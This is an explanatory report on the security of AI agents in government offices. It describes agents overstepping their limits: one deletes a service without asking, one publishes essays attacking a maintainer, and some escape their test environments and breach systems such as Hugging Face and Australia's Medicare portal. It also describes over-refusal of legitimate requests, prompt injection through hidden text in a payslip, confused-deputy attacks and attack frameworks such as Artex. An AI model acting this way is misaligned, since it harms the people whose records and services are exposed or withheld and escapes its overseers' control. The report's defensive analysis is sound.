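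A second problem with sharing the helper is whose access it uses. Some agents use the access of whoever is asking, while others use their maker's, which is simpler to set up because colleagues need no permissions of their own. The supervisor can open fraud investigation files, but most caseworkers cannot. If the helper runs with the supervisor's access, a new caseworker could ask why a neighbor's payments stopped and receive a summary of the investigation. The caseworker may have asked in good faith and not know that the answer came from a restricted file.

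Attached files can cause the same leak. When the supervisor uploads a spreadsheet to the helper, the helper has its own copy, which the restrictions on the original folder may no longer protect. The copy also goes out of date, so a caseworker could get last year's income limit from the helper months after the office corrected the original.

On a classified network, the same kind of mistake would break the need-to-know rule, under which a clearance alone does not entitle someone to see a document. The Pentagon's launch notice encourages sharing agents with teams but does not specify whose access a shared agent uses.

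The third fault is putting secrets into the instructions. Suppose the helper needs to log in to an old database, so the supervisor types the password into its instructions and adds a line telling it never to reveal the password. That line offers weak protection because the instructions enter the model's context window on every run, and a user may be able to get the model to repeat them. Anyone who copies the helper to make their own version also copies the password. The five countries' agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organizations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly, and a password typed into a shared agent has all three weaknesses.

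Secrets can include work rules as well as passwords. If the supervisor writes that claims under a certain amount never go to the fraud team, a dishonest applicant who learns this could keep claims below that amount to avoid the team's review.

When the supervisor leaves, a helper that depends on the supervisor's account may stop working once the office closes the account, and caseworkers who have relied on it for a year lose it without warning. If the helper has its own access, it may keep running with nobody to correct its instructions or answer for its mistakes. Military staff change posts every few years, and Glassman's account of the resignation program suggests that the Pentagon has also lost many civilians who might have built or maintained such tools. The guidance calls on organizations to define in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. If an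 organization names the agent's maker, it also has to transfer those duties to someone else when the maker leaves.

An office can hand over or shut down only the agents it knows about. Larry Kovalsky's warning that some agents already run inside government without the security team's knowledge applies most clearly to those that staff build with outside tools. Agents on a central platform are easier to track. The Pentagon could report 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions because GenAI.mil counts them. But a count provides much less information than an inventory, which would record each agent's owner, purpose, data, tools and users. The guidance goes further and recommends that organizations keep a trusted registry, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not listed.

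Even when an agency finds a faulty agent, it may no longer have a record of what the agent did. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo from the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create federal records. Whether a prompt, output or audit trail counts as a record depends on how the agency uses it, for example whether officials rely on it for a decision. Agencies may destroy some "transitory" records once they no longer need them. The five common uses of AI listed in the memo, from answering research questions to revising documents, all produce text for a person to read, so none closely matches an agent that changes records or sends letters. NARA states that the memo sets no security policy, so agencies that want to investigate agents will need their own rules for keeping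 logs.

### The patching agent

The guidance's example of a software-update agent shows how these faults combine. The organization lets the agent write to any part of the file system so that it can always install patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent for a security patch and tells it to delete the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent deletes them.

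Firewall logs record which connections the firewall allowed or blocked. Investigators use them to find out whether someone moved data off the network and where it went. Intruders have long deleted these logs to hide break-ins, but they normally have to gain an administrator's access first. Here the insider uses the agent's access instead.

The request reads like a message from a busy colleague and doesn't look technical or hostile. It combines a legitimate task with an improper one, and "clean up" could mean anything from compressing old files to erasing them. The agent also installs the patch, so the insider has a good explanation for having used the agent.

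Two mistakes made this possible. The organization gave the agent permission to change files unrelated to patching, and it let people without administrator rights give orders to an agent that had them. Correcting either mistake would have stopped this insider, but the other could still have caused harm. If only administrators could use the agent, one who was short of disk space could innocently make the same request and lose the same logs. If the agent could write only to the folders that patches need, someone outside the IT group could still tell it to install software on every device at a bad time.

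The agencies recommend that organizations require human approval for any request to delete logs, and that they run agents in areas where the agents cannot write to logs. They also want system designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because an agent could misjudge this. A person who builds an agent through a chatbot is in effect the system designer, and may not know that they need to make this decision.

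### Harm without an attacker

An agent can do serious damage while trying to complete its assigned task. The Financial Times reported the best-known recent example, which Breaking Defense summarized. An Amazon Web Services agent called Kiro was assigned to upgrade a software service and purportedly decided that the best way was to delete the service and start again. It did so without asking a human for permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

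Amazon disputed the report and blamed user error. It said misconfigured access controls had given the engineer broader permissions than expected, and argued that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Someone did set the permissions wrongly, and a script with the same permissions could also have deleted the service. But a person has to write the deletion into a script, where a colleague can find it before it runs. An agent can delete something during a run without anyone having planned it, so permissions that did no harm for years may become dangerous. Amazon's explanation should also worry agencies more than it reassures them, because if engineers at one of the world's largest cloud companies can leave an agent with too much access, an office manager using a no-code tool can make the same mistake.

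Breaking Defense gives two milder cases, neither involving a government. In one, a volunteer who maintains a public resource for the Python programming language rejected an agent's proposed code change. The agent then wrote and posted essays accusing him of "prejudice" against AI, apparently without human instruction. In the other, an agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". If an agency's agent published an angry essay about a citizen who had appealed a decision, it would create a legal problem, even if the agent had little access to anything else.

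Agents that draft documents do damage more slowly, when readers trust what they write. A language model can fill a gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention, and the guidance notes that even an agent connected to reference material may fall back on its training without indicating that it has done so. A staff estimate that understates the fuel needed for an operation looks just like a correct one, and a reviewing officer would have to redo some of the calculation to notice the error.

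Glassman told a success story that also illustrates this risk. A team with too few people owed Congress a report, and he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. They may well have been right, but they were judging their own report, and they had been too short-handed to write it in the usual way. Glassman did not name the report, so nobody outside can check it for errors. He also said there would not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains.

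Human review is therefore the main protection against a bad draft, but it weakens under the same conditions that make agents attractive. The Agriculture Department official whom Will quoted as calling human oversight "untenable" was also describing the effect of staff cuts.

### Oversight and surveys

Outside scrutiny of staff-built agents has barely begun. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Agent Designer opened to three million people the following month. GAO's finding does not show that any particular agent was unsafe, but even a full staff of ten would have been too small to review many of the 103,000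 agents.

There is no well-known public case of a staff-built agent causing serious harm in a US agency, a state government or another country's government. Small failures would rarely become public. A caseworker who saw a restricted file through a shared agent might never realize the file was restricted, and an office that found a wrong figure in a draft would simply correct it.

Surveys have been of little help so far, and companies with products to sell paid for the two most relevant ones. Okta, which sells identity and login software, sponsored a survey of 150 senior federal and defense leaders. The summary in Nextgov/FCW's *Navigating agentic AI security challenges in the federal boundary* reports "a need for security and governance", which Okta's products address. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, sponsored a survey of 200 federal technology managers in June 2026.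 The summary in Nextgov/FCW's *From Experimentation to Execution* emphasizes the barriers that keep agencies from using agents more widely. Neither summary gives percentages. An agency could learn more by asking its own staff which agents they have built, what those agents can access and who would look after them if their makers left.

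## Attack agents and stray agents from outside

An agency can lose data to an AI agent without running any AI itself. An attack agent runs the same loop as the benefits agent, but its goal is to get into someone else's network. Most of its tools are programs that security testers have used for years. In 2026, agents whose owners meant no harm also broke into other people's systems.

### What the agent does and what the operator does

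Breaking into a network involves many small searches, most of which fail. The intruder has to find out which of the target's systems can be reached from the internet, what software they run and whether that software has a known flaw. Once inside, the intruder looks for accounts with more access and for data worth taking. Software has automated individual steps for decades. A scanner could list ten thousand machines overnight, but a skilled person still had to read the list and decide what to try next. An attack agent now does much of that work.

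In November 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* described attacks as "not yet fully autonomous" because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the work. For example, an operator might give an agent a list of two hundred state and local benefits offices and tell it to look for applicant records. The agent would try to break into all of them, and the operator would only need to pay attention to the few where it succeeded.

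The best-known agentic offensive framework is Artex. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 as a cyber defense tool, and hackers adapted it, according to Constantin (2026) in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. The engineer closed the project on October 8, but by then people had copied it more than 12,000 times. The FBI warned that a commercial version was also circulating, Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*.

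Artex contains no language model of its own, so its users connect it to one they rent or run themselves. If an AI company bans a hacker's account, the hacker therefore only has to switch models. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI examined, partly because they were cheap. Some hackers don't pay for a model at all. Amazon found groups that used Artex to steal access keys for AI services and then used the stolen keys to run more attacks.

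The Canadian center estimated that 46 percent of the servers and other infrastructure it had identified worldwide for such tools was for Artex, 28 percent for CyberStrikeAI and 14 percent for PentAGI. These figures don't measure how many break-ins involved each tool. Some of the infrastructure may belong to legitimate testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks and report what they find.

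Joe Lin, who runs the American offensive cyber company Twenty, said that attackers using these tools gain speed by "trading off on stealth" and on depth. The FBI found that Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off defenders' sensors. A spy who hopes to read a ministry's email for years would therefore have good reason to work by hand, but being detected matters much less to someone checking which of two hundred offices left a server unpatched.

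### CISA's alert of November 30

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is the US government's main public statement on attack agents. By November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure operators. It named Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI as examples of these frameworks.

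CISA's central judgment is that the frameworks add speed and scale but no new methods. That puts at risk offices that used to be safe mainly because nobody had time to attack them. CISA adds that attackers now try a wider variety of routes.

Suppose a county benefits office takes 14 days to install an urgent security update. If an attacker probes its server once a year, on a random day, the chance that the probe falls within those 14 days is 14/365, or about 4 percent. If an agent probes the server every week, it will do so twice before the office installs the update. The office is then almost certain to be probed while it is vulnerable, even though the flaw and the delay are the same, because probing now takes little of the attacker's time.

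CISA's advice is therefore familiar. It urges organizations to take systems off the internet where they can, install updates promptly, adopt login methods that phishing can't defeat, limit each account's permissions and divide networks into separate parts. Darren Guccione, who runs the password company Keeper Security, welcomed the advice and told Zurier that organizations cannot "layer defensive AI onto a broken foundation". Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos thought the government had acted late. Once the FBI has seen the same attack on three companies, he wants it to warn a fourth while there is still time.

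*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) relays a finding from the same weeks that is in tension with CISA's judgment. Amazon found that Chinese hackers had used Cairn while breaching several universities in Asia, allegedly to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Prompt updates don't protect against such a flaw because no update for it exists. One alleged case doesn't overturn what CISA saw across many incidents, but it is a reason not to assume that the judgment will hold beyond autumn 2026.

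Other governments issued similar warnings. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with common tools. Some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside networks, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026). Switzerland, Italy and Germany also published alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). These warnings are not fully independent, because the Canadian center contributed to CISA's alert, and CISA refers its readers to the British and Canadian advisories and to research by Google and Microsoft.

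Nobody outside government knows how many incidents "numerous" means. A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Companies that help victims of hacking told Reuters that they had handled between 30 and 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than the year before, but those figures cover breaches of every kind. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* listed only seven confirmed incidents worldwide between November 2025 and August 2026, including cases of AI systems escaping containment. CISA's language three months later suggests a steep rise, although a security company's list of public cases is not directly comparable with a government's caseload.

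### Intrusions into governments

The public cases differ in the strength of the evidence that AI was involved and of the evidence about who was responsible.

| Intrusion | Date | Evidence that AI was involved | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organizations, some of them government agencies | Detected September 2025, disclosed November 2025 | Anthropic's records of the attackers' use of its model | A Chinese state-sponsored group, in Anthropic's judgment, with high confidence |
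| Theft of Mexican government data | December 2025 to January 2026 | A security company's study of the hacker's exchanges with Claude | Unknown |
| Intelligence analysis system used by the CIA and other agencies | Reported November 2026 | US officials who spoke to The New York Times | China-linked hackers; officials "quite confident" |
| FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department | Reported late 2026 | Some officials and outside experts | China-linked hackers, "likely" |

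*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. At its busiest, the agent made several requests a second.

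The agent also made mistakes that a human hacker would not. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the obstacle is probably smaller now.

Anthropic was in a good position to know what its own model had done. Its claim that the people directing the model were linked to the Chinese state is harder to judge, because it published little evidence for it. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic released no technical traces that other organizations could look for in their own networks.

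In February 2026 Bloomberg reported, based on research by the Israeli company Gambit Security, that a hacker had used Claude over about a month to find weaknesses in Mexican government networks and write programs to exploit them. Gambit said the hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including material related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so that cannot mean one record per taxpayer, and the number of people affected is unclear.

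Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved, which supports the claim that someone misused its model. The extent of the theft is disputed. Mexico's electoral institute reported no unauthorized access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit did not tie the hacker to any known group. If the hacker was one person using a commercial chatbot, the case is in one respect more worrying than a state's campaign, because far more people could attempt the same thing.

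**The CIA and FBI intrusions.** On December 4, 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials believed hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks, and that the hackers had used the AI tool Artex. The officials were surest about the breach of an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyze publicly available information. They were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers were responsible, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

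It was less certain that the same hackers had attacked the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to check for wanted people and stolen property, but Constantin reports that some officials and experts thought they probably had. Officials also thought AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. It was still unclear how much damage the intrusions had done.

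The hackers' use of Artex does not help identify them, because thousands of people have copies. Microsoft has reported that Chinese state-aligned groups, including Salt Typhoon, use it, and that a Chinese actor it calls Storm-0940 used it against hundreds of organizations. These reports make the officials' account plausible, but criminals use the same software. Attributing the hack to China therefore requires other evidence, most of which the government has not published. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, did give the Times research based on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented.

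The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters (*China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, AsiaOne, 2026). China routinely denies such accusations. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, described the news as "a call to action" and wants the administration to rebuild CISA, which has lost many staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years.

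The Canadian government found unauthorized activity on its networks at about the same time. The Straits Times' *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline* (2026) reported that the hackers appeared to be using AI-enabled tools, and that some public web pages might go offline while staff installed security updates. Shutting down a website to protect it cuts off people who rely on it, such as those waiting on a benefit, just as an attack that disabled it would.

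The Canadian center had earlier traced months of attacks on organizations in many sectors to servers running Artex, but it did not attribute them to anyone. It noted that an organization can be targeted without being breached. News reports often blur that distinction, and a framework that tries to break into every system it can reach will target many organizations for each one it breaches.

Many agencies disclosed breaches in the autumn of 2026, but some of these breaches may have nothing to do with attack agents. Intruders were breaking into government networks long before such agents existed. Greig lists breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice, as well as the federal courts. The Treasury incident led the department's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, to take systems offline, but Greig does not tie it to AI.

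### Agents with no hostile owner

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

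Both parts of that verdict seem right. An agent with no plan to sell or publish health records will probably do less harm with them than a thief would. But the people in those records had no say in the agent's access, and for about three months their government could not check what the agent had accessed or warn anyone.

Stray agents also tried to get into US and Canadian government sites and failed. On September 29, the Canadian center issued a statement about suspicious activity on public websites, including the government's own. Some of the reports it had received involved suspected AI agents. Website operators often can't confirm that an agent was involved, because its requests may look much like those of a scanner or an impatient person, and the agent's owner may not know what it is doing.

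The victim of an intrusion can't easily tell a stray agent from an attack agent. Suppose a benefits office sees an unfamiliar program open forty case records. The program could belong to a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or an AI company whose agent has strayed from its task. The office has to treat the program as hostile because it can't wait to find out whose it is.

The difference between attack agents and stray agents matters more after the break-in. Spies don't tell their victims about it, but an AI company whose agent strayed into a network can explain what happened. It may also have a complete record of the agent's actions, which is far better evidence than investigators usually get. The value of this evidence depends on how soon the company notices the break-in and whether it tells the victim. Criminal hacking laws also tend to depend on intent, which is hard to establish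 when nobody intended the break-in. A government that wants prompt notice would do better to require it by law than to rely on the threat of prosecution.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and government suppliers

In July 2026 an agent that had left its test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and software for developers. Investigators counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

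The agent did not attack a government, but government agencies and their contractors use open models, many of which come from Hugging Face. After a break-in at a supplier like this, a customer has to find out whether the intruder changed any files the customer downloaded or took any access keys the customer had stored there. Comparing a model's digital fingerprint with the publisher's helps only if the intruder could not have changed the published fingerprint too. An agency can't begin these checks unless it knows which of its contractors use the service.

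Deliberate attackers also go through suppliers. Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed hackers used Artex in an attack on ConnectWise, whose software IT departments use to manage other organizations' computers. The FBI warned that Artex agents can work out which organizations trust one another and then break into a weak vendor. The benefits office may therefore lose its records through the company that prints its letters, even if its own security team is excellent. The agents are also good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody has retired.

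Government contracts often require suppliers to report security incidents, but a supplier may be unsure whether a stray agent counts as an incident if the agent took nothing of obvious value. Agencies could make this clear by defining an incident by the access a person or agent gained, whatever the motive.

### The arithmetic of machine speed

The Hugging Face figures give a rough idea of how fast an agent works compared with the people who have to stop it. The agent averaged 2.4 actions a minute if the 17,600 actions were spread over five full days, or 3.1 if the intrusion lasted exactly four days.

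A skilled person at a keyboard could keep up two or three actions a minute for a while, but would need 12 to 15 eight-hour shifts without a break to match the agent's total. The agent worked through four nights. The average also hides bursts. In Anthropic's 2025 case, the agent sometimes made several requests in one second. An operator can also run many agents at once.

Defenders work much more slowly. In a 2025 Prophet Security survey of 282 security leaders, an average of 56 minutes passed before anyone acted on an alert, and a full investigation took 70 minutes. These are managers' estimates for businesses in general, and Prophet Security sells AI for investigating alerts, so it benefits from alarming results. The figures are still useful as an order of magnitude.

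| Time after the first alert | Actions at 2.4 to 3.1 a minute |
|---|---|
| 56 minutes (someone first acts on it) | About 140 to 170 |
| 126 minutes (a 70-minute investigation then ends) | About 310 to 390 |
| 14 hours (the alert arrives at 6 p.m. and nobody looks until 8 a.m.) | About 2,000 to 2,600 |

The last row may be the most realistic for a small government office. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight, and many county offices are no better staffed.

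An attacker can do serious harm without taking thousands of actions. The FBI found that some Artex intrusions went from choosing a target to controlling an account with administrator powers in less than three hours. If an alert came an hour into one of these intrusions, and the team took 126 minutes to respond and investigate, the intruder would control the account before the team had finished. A team that responded in ten minutes would have a good chance of stopping the intrusion.

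The number of alerts is also a problem. If only one in a hundred of the 17,600 actions set off an alert, there would be 176 alerts. Investigating them separately, at 70 minutes each, would take an analyst about 205 hours, or five working weeks. A good analyst would soon notice that many came from the same source and treat them as one case. But this is harder when an agent tries many routes at once, because the alerts may come from different systems and look unrelated.

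Defenders also have some advantages. Most of an attack agent's actions achieve nothing, and a burst of failed attempts is easier to notice than one careful login with a stolen password. Defenders' software can also block an account in seconds if someone has authorized it beforehand, and the FBI's Countershift program urges organizations to make such decisions in advance. Without those decisions, an office may spend the first hour of an intrusion looking for the official who is allowed to disconnect the case system.

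## Why perimeter and access controls fit agents poorly

Fast software updates, strong logins and divided networks can stop an outside intruder, but they do much less against an agency's own agent that has been hijacked. The agent is already inside the network, uses a valid account and requests only what that account is allowed to access. These controls rest on assumptions about who makes requests and why that don't hold for agents.

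### The perimeter

A firewall at the edge of a network filters traffic by source, destination and type, and often scans it for known malware. It works best when harmful traffic comes from outside and looks different from ordinary traffic. NIST's SP 800-207, the 2020 publication on zero trust for federal agencies, notes that perimeter firewalls help block attackers from the internet but are less useful against attacks from inside.

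The attacker's payslip reaches the benefits office through a form that is open to the public. The payslip contains only text and no malware, so a firewall strict enough to block it would also block genuine payslips. The stolen records then leave in a letter, which the firewall cannot inspect if the office sends it by post.

Blocking the most obvious ways to send data out of a system can leave others open. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis from the Internet Storm Center at SANS, a security training organization, describes how the environment where ChatGPT runs code blocked outgoing web traffic but still allowed DNS queries, which computers use to look up the address behind a website's name. Researchers at Check Point hid data in the names they looked up and sent commands back through DNS as well. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no evidence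 that anyone had abused it.

Firewalls still matter, because an attack agent can't exploit a case system it can't reach. But they can't detect whether the benefits agent is working for the office or for an applicant.

### Logins

A login proves which account is being used. Strong login methods make it harder to use someone else's account, and agencies need them for agents too. But a hijacker doesn't need to steal the account, because the benefits agent logs in properly and then follows instructions in a stranger's payslip.

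When a caseworker's account opens a record, the caseworker presumably meant to open it, and a manager can ask why. The benefits agent uses one account for every caseworker's tasks and for any task an attacker gives it, so the login alone doesn't show whose task the agent is carrying out.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this gap in the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform. Amazon's system can tie every call to the agent's service role, but its permissions don't represent the person the agent is working for. Google's and Microsoft's platforms follow the same pattern. An investigator could therefore establish that the benefits agent opened a record, but not which caseworker's task, if any, required it.

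### Roles and permissions

Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs, so a new caseworker automatically gets whatever caseworkers need. Administrators have to know in advance what the job requires. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) argues that sixty years of access control rest on a similar assumption, that trusted code fixes the set of possible requests. This assumption fails for agents because they decide what to request as they work.

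They give the example of an agent that has to write a report. It could draft the report from approved records on a local machine, or send the same records to an outside analysis service. If it chooses the outside service, permission to send the records there appears to satisfy least privilege because it is no more than the agent's plan needs. But the permission is excessive, because the agent could have written the report locally without disclosing anything.

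Roles have always given people more access than any single task requires. A human caseworker, for example, can often open any record in the program. Agencies tolerate this because caseworkers know they should open only the records they need, can lose their jobs for snooping, and would take a long time to read thousands of files. When an agency gives an agent a caseworker's role, the agent gets the same broad permissions without most of those restraints.

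A role also usually specifies which tools an account may use, but not what it may do with them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines this gap in agent software. If the software lets an agent call a refund tool and accepts any well-formed amount and destination, the model decides who gets the money. Likewise, permission to send letters doesn't limit whose medical details the benefits agent can include in them.

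### Periodic review

An authorization to operate (ATO) and the reviews that follow it are based on the assumption that a system stays much the same between checks. Many changes to an agent are too small to look like a new system, such as an edit to its instructions, a supplier's update to a tool, or a note the agent saves that affects later runs. Some agents can install software or connect to new tool servers themselves. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent making the next call may then have quite different abilities from the one officials approved.

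Suppose the benefits agent handles 150 applications each working day and someone makes a harmful change to its instructions. If the office reviews the agent every 13 weeks and the change comes at a random time, it will go unreviewed for six and a half weeks on average. By then the agent will have processed about 4,900 applications. Even with monthly reviews, it would process about 1,600.

Reviews are better at finding faults that don't change. Any competent reviewer would notice that the benefits agent's account can open every record in the program. But if nobody acts on that finding, more frequent reviews won't help, because text in a payslip can hijack the agent in seconds without changing its set-up.

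### The confused deputy

The idea behind these failures long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from the late 1970s about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used its compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. They could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information.

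The compiler also recorded statistics on how customers used it, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to save the debugging information. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

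The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. It needed the company's authority to save statistics but should have used only the customer's to save debugging information.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler could have refused to save anything in that directory, but some customers might have had legitimate access to files there. It could have refused to overwrite the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have had to update the list of protected files whenever the company added one. Tymshare then let programs choose which of two authorities to use, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

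Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, which identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so could not have given one to the compiler. Hardy worked for a company that made a capability-based operating system, so he had a commercial interest in the idea, but his argument does not depend on it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

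An agent is harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler. A programmer could find every place where the compiler wrote a file and specify which authority to use there. An agent has no such fixed places, because the model chooses each action based on a context window that mixes the office's instructions with the applicant's text. Capabilities would help if each run received one only for the record it needed. If the agent held one for every case record, hidden text could still lead it to use the wrong one.

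The problem also has a simple formal version. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), R is the set of permitted pairs of subjects and resources. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a logged-in user and

(user, resource) is not in R, but (agent, resource) is in R.

An employee who cannot open the personnel database might ask an agent to show everyone's salaries, and the agent might use its own access to do so. The supervisor's helper that could summarize a fraud investigation for any caseworker has the same problem. The payslip attack is harder to detect because the attacker is not a user of the case system, which receives requests only from the agent and has no other user's permissions to check.

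### The procurement and ticket-handling agents

The procurement agent in the five-country guidance closely follows Hardy's pattern. Its authority over payments and contracts is like the compiler's authority over a directory, and the attacker's carefully worded requests are like the customer's file name. A stronger login would not help, because the agent logging in really is the organization's own.

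The organization described in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had two faults that Tymshare didn't. It checked the procurement agent's permissions only at deployment, and other agents gradually came to trust that agent's output. A payment agent might therefore release money on the procurement agent's approval without any further check. Tymshare knew that its billing information was gone, but this organization might not notice a problem, because the contract would be approved and the log would look normal.

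Spending limits on individual agents don't limit what the agents spend together. Wei and Xiong note that if an organization allows each of two agents to make one purchase, the agents can make two purchases for a task that needed only one. An attacker could similarly split a large payment among several agents so that each part falls within one agent's limit. To prevent this, the organization has to set a limit for the whole task and count all the agents' spending against it.

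In the guidance's example, an agent sorts customer support tickets using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. Suppose the agent starts at 9 a.m., an attacker takes over its scheduling component at 10, and security staff withdraw the agent's access at 11. The attacker can keep opening accounts until someone restarts the agent, because the system still relies on the 9 a.m. approval. If the system checked every request, it would refuse any made after 11.

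But checking every request would not have stopped the attacker between 10 and 11, because the policy still allowed the agent to open customer accounts. A fresh check would have returned the same result as the saved one. More frequent checks limit the damage after somebody notices an attack, but to stop the attack itself, the checks must also use better information.

### Whether an agent can check for itself

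The agent itself could provide better information by looking up whether a request is allowed before acting on it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how well agents do this on 100 difficult office tasks. Each task has two versions that differ in a single fact in the organization's records, which makes the request permissible in one version and forbidden in the other. In one task, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and company policy allows the agent to open the recipient's bank details only after someone has verified the recipient.

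To pass a pair, an agent had to complete the permitted version and do nothing forbidden in the other version. The best of 11 model set-ups passed 59.8 percent of the pairs. Reading protected information too early accounted for 78.3 percent of violations in the forbidden versions. Many agents opened the bank details while they were still looking up the policy, and then correctly refused to pay. A test of payments alone would have counted those runs as safe.

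Two set-ups of Gemini 4 opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden versions, which in a benefits office would expose private records. Two set-ups of GPT-6.2 rarely did so but refused between 32 and 45 percent of legitimate requests, which would delay benefit payments.

In a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, Zhao and Lin told the agents which checks to make, but not what the checks would find. Success rates, which had ranged from 31 to 86 percent depending on the model, rose to at least 97 percent for all four models tested. The supervisor who built a helper for thirty caseworkers could write such instructions in an afternoon.

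These results apply to users who ask, knowingly or not, for something they shouldn't have. Zhao and Lin did not put hidden instructions in the records, and a hijacked agent may skip the check or report a false result. They present the agent's judgment as one layer of protection alongside technical enforcement. They selected the 100 tasks partly for difficulty, so the 59.8 percent figure is probably lower than the rate for everyday office work.

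### A hijacked request in a zero trust network

Zero trust is the strongest of the existing approaches. SP 800-207 compares older networks to an airport, where everyone who passes the security checkpoint can move freely around the terminal. Zero trust puts a checkpoint in front of each resource. A policy enforcement point holds each request while a policy decision point decides whether to allow it.

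Suppose the benefits office protects its case system this way. While the agent is checking application 4471, hidden text in the payslip leads it to request record 2210, which belongs to a stranger.

| What the decision point checks | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: who is asking? | The benefits agent's registered account, with a valid credential | Pass |
| Device: is the machine safe? | An agency server with current updates and approved software | Pass |
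| Resource: what does this record require? | A login by an approved account from an agency machine | Pass |
| Policy: may this subject do this? | The benefits agent may read any case record in the program | Pass |

All four answers are correct, so the decision point has worked as designed, but the attacker still gets the record. Valenzuela writes in a SANS article, *The Agent Identity Problem*, that a compromised agent can have a valid identity, a trusted device and a normal-looking network address. SP 800-207 also acknowledges that someone with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to open.

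SP 800-207 recommends considering an account's recent history as well. In its example, an employee in a personnel office who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day suddenly opens more than 100, and the system sends an alert. That would catch many human thieves. But if the benefits agent handles 150 applications a day and opens two records for each, it normally opens 300. An alert set at the same multiple of normal use would not go off until the agent made at least 1,000 lookups in a day, so an attacker who took 40 records would go unnoticed. Counting lookups for each application would work much better, because a run that normally opens two records would stand out if it opened 42.

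To count that way, the system needs to know which application the agent is working on. The same fact would have stopped the very first theft. Let T be the set of records that the current task requires. The rule then becomes:

allow the request only if the agent may read the record and the record is in T.

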